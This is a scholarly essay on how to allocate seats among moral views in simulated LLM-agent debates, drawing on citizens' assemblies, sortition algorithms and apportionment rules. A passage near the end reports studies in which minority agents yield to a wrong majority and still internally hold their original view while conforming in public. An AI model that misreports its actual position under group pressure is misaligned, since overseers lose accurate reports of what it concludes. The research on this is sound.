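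False balance is harder to correct when one view has better arguments rather than more followers. Sunstein discusses deliberative polls, in which the political scientist James Fishkin brings together a varied group of citizens, with moderators and briefing papers that set out both sides. These groups don't systematically polarise. But Sunstein expects this balance to push support for each side towards 50 per cent, turning large majorities into small ones, and he says this happened in many of the polls. On one question, support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36 to 57 per cent. The figures don't show whether balance gave a weak case undeserved help or people were hearing a good case for the first time.

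Defenders of equal seats can reply that there is no agreed measure of which moral theory has the better arguments, and that an equal hearing is how people find out. This reply is reasonable for a dispute between utilitarians and deontologists, but it works badly when the dispute depends on a fact, such as how many patients a ventilator policy would save. The designer can then give every agent the same evidence and keep the equal hearing for the disagreement about values.

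Sunstein asks for less than equality. He wants no single view to be so dominant that people can't properly assess its reasonable competitors. He doesn't think every view needs a hearing. For example, he says a discussion of affirmative action doesn't need someone who wants to bring back slavery.

Equal seats force the designer to either exclude a view or give it a full share. If she adds a sixth view to the five, it gets a sixth of the votes, even if she thinks it has only a one in a hundred chance of being right. A small change of mind about whether to admit a view therefore makes a large difference to the result.

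### Equal voice without equal votes

The argument so far is almost entirely about speeches. A vote isn't a criticism of anything, so someone can accept all five steps and still reject equal votes.

Dryzek and Niemeyer leave open how their assembly would reach decisions. They allow that it might vote but don't argue for equal votes, and they deny that any discourse should have a veto. They also say that discourses need no moral standing beyond that of the people who hold them. This makes equal votes for views hard to defend as fair, because they can give people very unequal influence. In the ten-seat example, View A has one seat for every 6 per cent of the population and View D has one for every 18 per cent, so each follower of View A counts for three times as much as each follower of View D.

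Mansbridge makes a similar distinction. When an assembly is trying to understand a question, it needs, in theory, someone to present each relevant perspective. But when it has to settle a conflict of interests, she thinks each interest should have votes in proportion to the number of people who share it.

There is still a case for giving every view at least one vote. An agent that needs allies to pass its proposal has a reason to accommodate an opponent that has a vote, but can ignore one that doesn't. Mansbridge (2023), in *Contingent Yes Revisited*, accepts the criticism that she said too little in her original analysis about situations in which only power can counteract power. Debates in which agents bargain over amendments may be such situations. But this argument doesn't show that every view should have the same number of votes.

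The best argument for equal votes is probably that they are a natural place to start when a designer has no survey and no idea which of five theories is most likely to be right. But if that is her reason, she is allocating seats by credence and happens to have equal credences, so she should change the allocation once she learns more.

It seems better to set speaking time and voting weight separately. The designer can give every view the same speaking time and then weight the votes to suit the purpose, much as Ouwerx and colleagues weight the delegates' scores. If the purpose is only to collect arguments, she can leave out the vote.

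### One spokesman or several

If one good advocate is enough, it isn't obvious why each view in the ten-seat example needs two. With one seat each, the motion would still fail, with two votes out of five.

Dryzek and Niemeyer would give each discourse several representatives because of what they call the "lottery of talent". Some people speak better than others, and a discourse shouldn't lose the argument because its only representative is a poor speaker. Having several would at least even out the luck.

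This kind of luck plays a much smaller role when the agents share a base model, though the same persona can still produce a good speech on one run and a poor one on the next. The designer can deal with that without adding a second seat, either by generating several drafts and using the best or by running the whole debate several times.

The more serious differences are systematic. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that followers of some discourses may articulate them better than followers of others. Similarly, a base model may argue best for the views that are defended often and well in its training text. The models' mistakes about schools of Islamic law in *JaleesBench* suggest how large the gaps in a model's knowledge can be. A second agent with the same model and persona would probably have the same gaps, so better instructions, relevant reading or a different base model would help a poorly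 argued view more than another seat.

Mansbridge gives four practical reasons why disadvantaged groups often need more than one representative, and most of them are also weaker for agents:

- **Ideas:** Several representatives can develop ideas together. This could work for agents, provided that they have something different to contribute.
- **Confidence:** People may not voice a minority position until they have company, and a lone speaker may not convince others that the group really holds it. A program gives every agent its turn regardless, but a lone agent might still fail to convince the others.
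- **Committees:** Legislatures do much of their work in committees, and one person can't sit on all of them. A designer can run a copy of the same agent in each.
- **Internal disagreement:** No group has a single opinion, and one or two people can't easily convey the range.

Mansbridge considers the last reason the most important, and it applies to agents as much as to people. One utilitarian might judge each act by its results, while another asks which general rules would have the best results. They would disagree about whether a doctor may lie to a patient if the lie would do some good, and the other agents would learn something from hearing both. The designer would then have to decide whether the two agents share one view or hold separate views that each deserve two seats, which could change the vote. But if she gives both agents the same persona, she might as well run the debate with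 five seats, which would halve the number of speeches.

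## Seats in proportion to how many people hold a view

In the ten-seat example, equal seats make each follower of View A count three times as much as each follower of View D. Many people would call that undemocratic. If people count equally, a body that represents the public should resemble it, so a view that 36 per cent of people hold should get about 36 per cent of the seats.

This argument is strongest when the debate is meant to show what the public would conclude. How closely a panel resembles the public also seems to affect whether people accept a decision. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, ran a survey experiment on mini-publics (citizens' assemblies and similar panels). The 1,308 participants considered a decision more legitimate when a mini-public had taken part in it. But even small biases in the mini-public's membership reduced this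 gain substantially, and larger ones could eliminate it.

But representatives can resemble people without having their permission. Brown (2006), in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, points out that citizens might agree to have their rulers chosen by lot, but the lot doesn't express anyone's consent. He also worries that when a panel claims to show what citizens would think if they deliberated, other citizens may see no reason to deliberate themselves. This worry is greater for a simulated debate, which is cheaper than a panel and involves no citizens.

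### How citizens' assemblies recruit

Organisers of mini-publics have a lot of experience in making small groups resemble large ones. One example is Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to advise Parliament on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions. Recruitment had three stages:

1. **Invitation.** Parliament sent 30,000 letters. Four fifths went to random addresses from across the country and one fifth to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply.
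2. **Volunteering.** 1,748 people, or 5.8 per cent, said they were willing to take part, and answered a few questions about themselves.
3. **Selection.** A computer picked 110 of them at random, subject to quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change.

The second stage causes most of the problems. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found a median acceptance rate of 4 per cent across 343 mini-publics with usable figures. They cite research finding that some people refuse because they dislike public meetings, doubt their own political abilities, or expect the panel to change nothing. If people with these attitudes also tend to have different opinions on the topic, the panel will be biased whatever its size.

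Quotas correct part of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. Graduates, for example, are more likely to volunteer, so organisers limit how many of them can serve. But a quota for people without degrees can only be filled by those who volunteered, and they may enjoy meetings more than other people without degrees do.

Simulated debates can have this problem too, even though a persona can't turn down an invitation. Designers who want realistic personas usually have to build them from surveys, which many people refuse to answer.

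### Fair chances for volunteers

Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four that must have two of each. Both non-graduates are certain to get in, while the graduates have an average chance of one in four. No selection method can change that average, but a bad one might pick the same two graduates every time.

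Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that the methods then in use had this kind of fault. Those methods added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. They usually found a panel that met the quotas, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being on it. The researchers' own algorithm, LEXIMIN, designs the whole lottery before drawing anyone:

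1. It starts with a few panels that meet every quota.
2. It finds the fairest lottery over those panels. The fairest lottery makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would do most to make the lottery fairer, and adds it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no further panel would help.
5. It draws one panel from the final lottery.

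There are far too many possible panels to list, but the method still works because some lottery over a fairly small number of them is always as fair as any lottery over all of them.

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In one, the organisers had to choose 110 people from 1,727 volunteers, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4 per cent. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. In nine of the ten assemblies, the older algorithm gave somebody a chance close to zero. People with certain combinations of characteristics were more likely to be in this position, so the older algorithm may have excluded some kinds of people altogether.

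A persona loses nothing by not being picked, so fairness to volunteers doesn't matter in a simulated debate. But if certain kinds of persona never get picked, the debate will be missing whatever they would have said.

A newer algorithm may be better for that purpose. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) explain in *Maximally Random Sortition* that LEXIMIN's lottery covers only a few panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend heavily on another's. (Sortition means choosing members of a body by lottery.) Their algorithm, MAXENTROPY, gives every valid panel the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing names from a hat and starting again whenever the panel breaks a quota, but much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems.

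MAXENTROPY gives volunteers less equal chances of being selected than LEXIMIN does. But when de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas, such as age, MAXENTROPY's panels were more likely to meet the missing quotas by luck. This helps a designer who may have forgotten to list something important.

### Quotas for opinions

Most organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age and education, partly hoping to get a range of views. A census provides reliable targets for these quotas, but Brown gives several reasons to doubt that they produce the right mix of opinions. Everyone belongs to many groups, and nobody knows in advance which of them will matter most to a given person. Members of the same group often disagree. And if organisers treat a member as the spokesman for a group's fixed interests, they rule out the change of mind that deliberation is supposed to allow.

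Brown thinks members of a group are more likely to share experiences, and therefore to raise the same questions, than to reach the same conclusions. A panel can raise those questions if it has at least one member from each relevant group, and he would accept over-representing small groups to include them all. On his account, demographic quotas are a good way to collect perspectives, but they don't show that a panel's opinions match the public's.

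A more direct approach is to ask volunteers what they think. Climate Assembly UK asked them how concerned they were about climate change, using a question from a July 2019 Ipsos MORI poll.

| Concern about climate change | Members if exactly in proportion to the poll | Actual members |
|---|---|---|
| Very | 56 | 53 |
| Fairly | 36 | 35 |
| Not very | 10 | 16 |
| Not at all | 5 | 3 |
| Other answers | 1 | 1 |

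The match is close, though the organisers deliberately chose a few extra people from the two unconcerned groups combined. Even so, people who were not at all concerned got fewer seats than their share.

Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, recommend that other assemblies copy the opinion quota, but they found that it hadn't balanced party allegiance. About 18 per cent of the members felt close to the Green Party, which won the votes of only 1.8 per cent of eligible voters in the 2019 election. The comparison exaggerates the bias, since many eligible people didn't vote, and some who felt close to the Greens probably voted for a party with a better chance of winning. Still, the gap is large, and Elstub and colleagues suggest asking about party allegiance as well.

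Daw's *Who's in the Room?* compared the members of two Swedish national mini-publics, before deliberation, with the Swedish public. A food panel recruited with geographical and demographic quotas differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions. A climate assembly that added quotas for voting intention and worry about the climate differed significantly on only 3 of 26. This suggests that opinion quotas help, but the comparison is rough. The climate assembly also paid its members more, which may have attracted a wider range of people. Neither body included the people most sceptical of climate policy.

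Opinion quotas are also only as accurate as the poll used to set them. In the Ipsos MORI poll, 85 per cent of people were very or fairly concerned about climate change, compared with 80 per cent in a later survey by Elstub and colleagues. In an assembly of 108, that difference amounts to about five seats.

### The chance of missing a view

Even a perfect lottery, in which everyone accepts the invitation, can miss a view by bad luck. If a share p of the population holds a view, the chance that a randomly chosen person doesn't hold it is 1 − p. With n seats filled independently from a large population, the chance that nobody holds it is

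(1 − p)ⁿ.

If seats are filled by drawing people at random, a view held by 5 per cent of people has about a 74 per cent chance of getting no seat when there are six seats, 36 per cent when there are 20 and 0.6 per cent when there are 100. A designer who wants a 95 per cent chance of including the view needs at least 59 seats.

Refusals make it more likely that a minority view gets no seat. If the 5 per cent of people who hold a view are half as likely as others to accept, they make up only about 2.6 per cent of the volunteers, and the chance that none of them gets one of the 20 seats rises from 36 to 59 per cent.

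In the ten-seat example, a random draw would leave out View A 28 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five views gets no seat is about 62 per cent.

Small panels can also get the balance of opinion wrong even when they leave no one out. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60 per cent of the public supports a policy, random samples of 40 people, the median size of the mini-publics in their data, will usually show between 45 and 75 per cent support. Quotas don't remove the problem, because there are too many combinations of characteristics to cover. Five age groups, five income groups, five levels of education, five regions and two genders already make 1,250 combinations.

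A designer who knows how many people hold each view can avoid these risks by assigning the seats directly. A lottery is more useful when she has a large collection of realistic personas and doesn't know which of their characteristics will matter, since it gives every persona some chance of a seat.

### Turning shares into seats

Shares rarely come out as whole seats, so the designer needs a rule for rounding. A common one is the largest-remainder method. The designer multiplies each view's share by the total number of seats to get its quota, and gives the view the whole-number part of that quota. The remaining seats go, one each, to the views whose quotas have the largest fractional parts.

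| View | Share | Quota | Whole seats | Fraction | Final seats | Position on the motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | For |
| B | 14% | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | For |
| C | 20% | 2.0 | 2 | 0.0 | 2 | Against |
| D | 36% | 3.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | Against |
| E | 18% | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | Against |

The whole numbers add up to eight, and the two remaining seats go to E and D. The motion gets two of the ten votes and fails. It also failed with equal seats, when it got four votes.

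Two votes out of ten understate the motion's support, because 26 per cent of the population holds View A or View B. With 50 seats, the five views would get exactly 6, 7, 10, 18 and 9, and the motion would get 13 votes, or 26 per cent. However, few people would want to read the transcript of a 50-seat debate.

Another flaw of the method is that a view can lose a seat when the total number of seats increases. View A gets two seats out of 12 but only one out of 13, because its fraction is then smaller than those of B, C and D, which take the three leftover seats. This is called the Alabama paradox. After the American census of 1880, officials calculated that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of Representatives with 299 members, but seven in a House with 300.

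The designer of a simulated debate can avoid rounding the votes by seating one agent for each view and multiplying its vote by the view's share, so that the motion gets exactly 26 per cent. This would be harder in a citizens' assembly. Spada and Peixoto note that members expect their votes to count equally, and that weighting them differently would change what people regard as a legitimate decision. Agents don't have this expectation, but the people who read the result might.

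### Which population to count

Allocating seats in proportion to support assumes that the designer knows whose opinions to count. Climate Assembly UK invited residents aged 16 or over, which makes sense for advice to the British Parliament. But British emissions also affect people in Bangladesh, and counting the whole world's opinions could lead to a very different allocation of seats.

Dryzek and Niemeyer think many modern decisions have no clearly bounded public. Their example is the World Trade Organization, whose rules affect people almost everywhere. They can imagine global elections to its board but see no feasible way to hold them. They prefer to represent discourses partly because researchers can list the main ways of thinking about trade without first deciding who belongs to the public.

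They also point out that discourses can disagree about who the public is. A cosmopolitan thinks of all humanity, and a nationalist thinks of one nation. If both have seats in a debate about foreign aid, the designer sides with one of them when she picks a population to survey.

Future people are even harder to represent proportionally. Nobody can survey them, and if humanity survives long enough, they will greatly outnumber everyone alive today. Counting them equally would then give them nearly all the seats, and the designer would have to guess what they think.

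Even within one country, the count of people who hold a view depends on the list they are sampled from. Spada and Peixoto note that electoral registers can leave out immigrants and homeless people, who might have distinctive views about housing, for example. A designer who bases seat shares on a survey should at least find out whom the survey could reach.

Someone who cares more about expertise than democracy might count only philosophers. This is a different kind of argument, because philosophers would get seats for being likely to be right.

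### Popularity and moral truth

If popular views are more likely to be true, proportional seats would also suit a debate about what is right. A well-known argument for that premise relies on a result from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. He showed that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is more likely to be right than any one member. With 1,001 people who each have a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time.

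But the same argument implies that a majority does worse than an individual when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person has a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 26 per cent of the time. People have often shared the same moral mistake. In the 1950s, for example, most Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people. People also learn much of their morality from their parents, their religion and one another, so a million people who share a view have not each reached it independently.

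A moral view's popularity seems to be weak evidence that it is true. If nearly everyone who has thought about a practice finds it cruel, that is a reason to reconsider a theory that permits it. It is much less clear that a theory held by 36 per cent of people is three times as likely to be true as one held by 12 per cent.

The democratic case for proportional seats is that people can have an equal claim to influence a decision even if some of them are wrong. Designers who allocate seats for this reason should present the debate's result as what the public thinks, or might come to think, rather than as the answer to the moral question.

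### People who hold several views

The example also assumes that each person holds exactly one of the five views, but in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, even professional philosophers often endorsed more than one moral theory, or none of those listed. Brown notes that ordinary citizens' opinions are often "inchoate or nonexistent". A survey can make such people choose an answer, but that answer may be weak evidence of what they believe.

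Broad categories also hide disagreement. Two people can both be very concerned about climate change while one wants more nuclear power stations and the other wants none.

Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another because she fears the first would cut her job. Her vote records only one side of her thinking. They argue that including both sides would represent her more completely, since she would not have to suppress one of them before the debate started.

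A head count can also leave out a view that everyone partly holds. Suppose everyone in a town cares mostly about fairness and somewhat about loyalty. If the designer counts only each person's main concern, fairness gets all ten seats. If she instead asks each person to divide 100 points between the two, and everyone gives 70 to fairness, then fairness gets seven seats and loyalty gets three. The second method seems better, although people may find it hard to say why they gave loyalty 30 points rather than 20.

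### An agent for each person

Giving each person an agent is the most thorough way to avoid sorting people into views. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues studied, an agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a memory file, so it can join debates without asking the user again. Nobody has to draw up a list of views or round any fractions. If 36 per cent of users hold a view, and their agents represent them accurately, 36 per cent of the agents will argue for it.

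The users are still volunteers, so they may not resemble any wider population. At the time of the study, the platform had 159 agents. A government could instead recruit users by lottery, but some people would decline, as they do when invited to a citizens' assembly.

The larger problem is whether the agents represent their users accurately. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each debate were, with higher scores meaning more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic averaged 0.649. So the agents tended to sound more alike when they hadn't interviewed their users, and the debate in which most opinions opened with the same phrase was only the most extreme case.

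Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic, and users who chose to be interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. But the result fits the suspicion that agents fall back on the base model's usual answer when they don't know what their users think. Knowing more about a user in general didn't seem to help, since agents with longer memory files wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

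If 5 per cent of users hold an unusual view but their agents write the same bland opinion as all the others, each of those users has a seat and the view still goes unheard. This could undo the main advantage of the design. A single persona with clear instructions to defend the view would serve those users better. Personas built from demographic records don't solve the problem either, since Jang and colleagues found that their answers often differed widely from those of real people.

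Users can correct their agents at any time, and each week the platform emails them one of their agent's recent actions to review. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but some may never have read what their agents wrote. It would be more sensible for the agent to ask its user a few questions about the topic before it speaks, even though it could then join fewer debates.

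## Guaranteed and extra seats for small or disadvantaged groups

When seats are proportional, a view that 3 per cent of people hold will usually get no seat in a ten-seat debate. A designer can avoid this without returning to equal seats by adjusting the proportional shares. She can guarantee every view a minimum (a floor) or give some views more than their share (over-representation).

People defend guaranteed and extra seats on several grounds. Other members may ignore a group's only representative. A country may want to make amends for shutting a group out of past decisions. And the people with the most to lose may be few. For example, a rule for rationing ventilators matters enormously to people who already depend on one at home, but ten random members of the public would almost never include any of them.

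### Two added seats in British Columbia

The Canadian province of British Columbia recruited a Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform in 2003 to consider a new voting system. According to the assembly's own account, *How members were selected*, letters first went to 15,800 people on the voters list, 200 in each of 79 electoral districts. Volunteers went to regional meetings, and a draw picked one man and one woman from each district.

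When staff telephoned the assembly's 158 members, they found only one with Aboriginal ancestry, a woman who had recently discovered her Métis roots. The chair, Jack Blaney, asked the provincial cabinet for two more seats. In the news release *Citizens' Assembly request approved* (2003), he called clear Aboriginal representation "fundamental" to the assembly's credibility. Staff then wrote to the volunteers who had not been selected, asked those who were Aboriginal to get in touch, and drew two of their names from a hat.

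Even with these seats, Aboriginal people had less than their share. BC Stats' *Statistical Profiles of Aboriginal Peoples* gives 170,020 Aboriginal residents in the 2001 census, or 4.4 per cent of the province, which is equivalent to about seven seats out of 160. The original shortage probably wasn't due to chance. If 4.4 per cent of the people in the draw had been Aboriginal, 158 random picks would have produced at most one Aboriginal member less than 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the census includes children and the letters went only to registered voters, but it suggests that Aboriginal people were less likely to be registered or to volunteer.

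Both new members belonged to the same nation, the Nisga'a, as the assembly announced in *Citizens' Assembly gets last members* (2003). One was a payroll clerk for the Nisga'a Valley Health Board and the other worked in a tyre company's retread shop, so they may have seen the province quite differently. But none of the province's many other First Nations gained a seat.

Blaney's reason doesn't apply well to simulated debates. The assembly gained credibility because two Aboriginal citizens took part. An Aboriginal persona written by a researcher doesn't give anyone a part in the decision, and Aboriginal readers might reasonably resent it. An extra agent also doesn't make amends for past exclusion. If that exclusion kept a group's arguments out of the models' training text, better source material would help more than another seat.

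### More seats per head in the European Parliament

The European Parliament deliberately over-represents small countries. Under a principle called degressive proportionality, larger countries get more seats in total but fewer per person. For 2024 to 2029, Germany has 96 seats, the most the treaty allows, and Malta has six, the fewest (European Parliament, 2023). Germany has about 83.2 million people and Malta about 521,000, so there is one seat for every 867,000 Germans and one for every 87,000 Maltese.

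Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024), in *Power Compromise*, describe two formulas that would produce this pattern. The simpler one, the Cambridge Compromise, gives every country five seats plus one for every 754,000 people or part of that number, up to the maximum of 96. The one they recommend gives a country with p people

4 + p^0.8095 / 28,321

seats, rounded up. For Malta, the power turns 520,971 people into 42,439 "adjusted units", which are worth 1.5 seats. Adding four gives 5.5, and rounding up gives six. Raising numbers to a power below one shrinks large populations more than small ones, so Malta keeps 8 per cent of its original figure and Germany only 3 per cent. Pukelsheim and Grimmett admit that nobody can say what an adjusted unit means. The exponent is still useful as a dial. At 1, the seats above the minimum follow population exactly, and at 0 every country gets the same number.

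The actual allocation follows neither formula. The European Council has repeatedly asked Parliament to propose a fixed method, but Parliament had not yet done so as of January 2024, according to a draft from one of its committees.

A designer could apply either formula to moral views, but the European justification wouldn't apply. Parliament described the arrangement in 2007 as solidarity, in which the larger countries agree to be under-represented. The followers of a popular moral view have made no such agreement. Small countries also have several political parties of their own, and one or two seats would leave most of them unrepresented. That is a reason to give a varied group more speakers, but not to make each of its members count ten times as much in the vote.

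Unequal stakes, the basis of Warren's proposal, provide a better reason for extra votes. But this reason applies to people with a lot to lose, whatever the size of their group. Landlords are a small group in a debate about rent control, and few people would call them disadvantaged. In a town where most people own their homes, tenants facing eviction are a small group too, and a bonus for every small group would help landlords as much as those tenants.

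### A floor in the ten-seat example

Suppose the designer gives each of the five views one seat and shares out the other five by credence, using the largest-remainder method.

| View | Guaranteed seat | Quota from the other five | Extra seats | Total | Position on the motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.30 | 2 | 3 | For |
| B | 1 | 1.30 | 1 | 2 | For |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | Against |
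| D | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | Against |
| E | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 | Against |

The vote is a five-five tie, so the motion falls one short of the six votes it needs. Rounding caused the tie, since views A and B would otherwise have 5.6 votes between them and the other three views 4.4.

If the designer instead allocates the last five seats in proportion to population, the totals for A to E are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2, and the motion loses by seven to three. Allocating all ten seats in proportion to the square roots of the population shares, with no floor, happens to give the same totals.

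View A most needs the floor if the designer uses population figures, and View D does if she uses her credences. View D is the most popular of the five views, so it hardly needs protection as a small group. The floor would protect it only from the designer's low credence in it.

One guaranteed seat per view is also a high floor when there are only ten seats, because it uses up half of them. Under the formula that Pukelsheim and Grimmett recommend, 27 countries share 108 guaranteed seats out of 720, or 15 per cent. The designer could copy that proportion by weighting the votes, splitting 15 per cent of the total weight equally among the views and dividing the rest in proportion to credence. The motion would then get 67 per cent of the vote and pass.

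### Critical mass

A guaranteed seat achieves little if the person in it hardly speaks. Supporters of quotas therefore often aim for a critical mass, a share of seats large enough for a group's members to participate fully. The European Union and the United Nations, among others, have called for women to hold at least 30 per cent of the seats in political bodies.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether having more women in a group is enough to give them an equal share of the speaking time. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, each with between zero and five women, and told each group to decide either by majority or unanimously. The groups discussed how to redistribute money that their members were about to earn. The researchers recorded each person separately and measured how long each one spoke, with 20 per cent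 of the group's speaking time as an equal share.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, women reached an equal share of the conversation only when they made up four fifths of the group, far above the usual target. Under unanimity, even a lone woman came close. Karpowitz and colleagues think this is because a group that needs every vote expects to hear from everyone. Unanimity helped a lone man even more, who took 29 per cent of the conversation. Each combination had only six to ten groups, and all participants were white and non-Hispanic, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the amount of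 talk clearly mattered, because members were more likely to name someone who had talked a lot as the group's most influential member.

So requiring unanimity may help a lone member as much as several allies would. But it also gives everyone a veto, so the motion in the ten-seat example could never pass while three views opposed it. Karpowitz and colleagues also note that unanimity can put pressure on a minority to give in at the end.

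Researchers have proposed three explanations for why women speak less when outnumbered. Being in a minority lowers their status in the group. They may defer to men on politics, which people have long seen as a male subject. And mostly male groups tend to talk in a more competitive style, which can put women off. It isn't clear that any of these explanations apply to simulated agents, since a program assigns their turns. Base models may have learned to defer more to a surgeon persona than to a nurse persona, but that needs testing.

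### Outnumbered agents

Agents could still be affected by being outnumbered, because they read one another's answers. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured this in ordinary debates among copies of a small model, on questions about mathematics, science and common misconceptions. Agents in a minority that had the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one between 22.5 and 51.4 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Minority agents switched more often when the majority was right, between 65 and 79 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply following the majority.

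Moral questions have no answer key, and a model may keep to an assigned persona more firmly than to its answer to a sum. But *Silent Dissent* (2026) cites an experiment closer to a moral debate, in which most agents given private opinions that opposed a group's norm conformed in public. *Silent Dissent* also examined the models' internal activity and found that agents that gave way still represented their original premise. A unanimous vote may therefore hide disagreement. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), one agent's switch to a worse majority answer could erase what the group had gained from discussion.

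In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people went along with a wrong majority much less often when one other person gave the right answer. If agents behave similarly, a second utilitarian could help the first keep its position even if it had nothing new to contribute. This may be the best argument for giving a small view a second seat.

A designer can first try simpler remedies, such as private polls before the debate and Dryzek and Niemeyer's rule that a change of mind must make sense within the speaker's own view. It is harder to tell whether a speaker was persuaded or just gave in. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that debate can expose errors or suppress correct minority opinions, and that existing methods don't distinguish the two. If a lone deontologist gives way, the designer could rerun the debate with several deontologists and the same opposing argument. If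 they reject the argument, the lone deontologist probably gave way because it was outnumbered.

### Meeting alone first

A disadvantaged group can also meet on its own before it joins the full debate, which political scientists call enclave deliberation. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality*, argue that this lets people work out their common interests and develop arguments that more powerful members might otherwise crowd out. They accept that like-minded groups can polarise or stop noticing evidence against their views, so they want the group to have contact with outsiders before and after it meets.

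One example is a panel of 12 people in Silicon Valley in 2006, who discussed whether local governments should build broadband networks. All of them belonged to groups least likely to have broadband at home, such as poor, elderly or disabled people. Over three weekends they prepared questions, put them to 11 experts at a public hearing, and agreed on recommendations. Some months later, 60 people from local government, community groups and internet providers discussed the results.

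After the first weekend, many of the panel's members couldn't name anything they disagreed about, but by the end all 12 could. They argued at length about free internet access for poor households. Some thought it essential, while others feared that people wouldn't value a free service or that it would be worse than a paid one. They agreed on a "free or discounted" service with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price version. They also raised the protection of users' privacy, which the organisers' briefing hadn't mentioned.

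This is encouraging, but the case can't show that meeting alone makes a later mixed session fairer, because there was no mixed panel for comparison and the 12 didn't later deliberate with a mixed group of citizens. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes several ways to combine separate and mixed meetings, using a series of American dialogues about racism as an example.

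A preliminary session makes more sense for a group that shares a position in society, as the Silicon Valley panel did, than for one that shares an opinion. Two agents for the same moral theory are like the groups in typical experiments on polarisation, and might only make each other more certain. But among the neighbours of a nuclear plant, one persona might work there, another might want to move away, and a third might have inherited a farm next door. They could meet first and send one spokesman to the main debate with an account of where they disagreed. This would get more than one side of their case across while using only one seat.

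### Speaking for those who can't attend

Future people and animals can't attend meetings, so proxies have to speak for them. A guaranteed minimum number of seats suits them better than a proportional share because it brings their interests into the debate however many of them there will be.

Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews the work of public bodies and makes recommendations on behalf of people not yet born. The commissioner has no vote in the Welsh parliament and is appointed by the Welsh government, so current politicians choose who speaks for the future people their decisions will affect.

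A simulated debate has the same difficulty, and the designer has even more power, because she both chooses the proxy and writes its instructions. An animal welfare scientist might tell an agent for hens to ask for larger cages, while an animal rights philosopher would tell it to demand an end to egg farming, and the hens have authorized neither of them. Brown observes that people who claim to represent future generations or nonhumans often rely on the authority of experts instead of an election. He also thinks that someone chosen to present a perspective can at most be held to presenting the one they promised. Hens can't check this themselves, so the designer should publish the proxy's instructions and ask someone independent to compare them with its speeches.

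Experts have a stronger claim to write the parts of those instructions that describe interests than the parts that weigh them. Scientists can find out what hens want by measuring how heavy a door they will push to reach a nest. Such measurements can't settle how much a hen's frustration should count against the price of eggs, so the proxy could report the hen's interests and leave their weight to the debate among moral theories. The interests of people born in 2300 are harder to identify. They will presumably need food and breathable air, but nobody knows what they will think a good life is, and a proxy that claims to know will probably be repeating the designer's opinion.

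## Seats in proportion to credence

None of the seat rules described so far depends on how likely a view is to be true. That is odd if the purpose of the debate is to help somebody do the right thing. Under a credence rule, a theory that the designer considers twice as likely to be true as another gets twice as many seats.

### The moral parliament

The rule comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty. People usually handle uncertainty about facts by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, gave an example of why this is hard to do with moral theories. Suppose an action creates a new person who is happy, but less happy than existing people, so that total happiness rises by five units and average happiness falls by two. Someone who is unsure whether the total or the average matters has no obvious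 way to weigh the gain in one against the loss in the other.

His suggestion, developed with his colleague Toby Ord, was the moral parliament, in which the theories' delegates bargain before they vote. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident in egoism, which tells her to pursue her own interests, and 10 per cent confident in utilitarianism. The egoists will get their way on most issues, but the utilitarians can give up their influence on other issues in return for getting their way on the one that matters most to them. She might then live selfishly but still donate part of her income to research on preventing human extinction.

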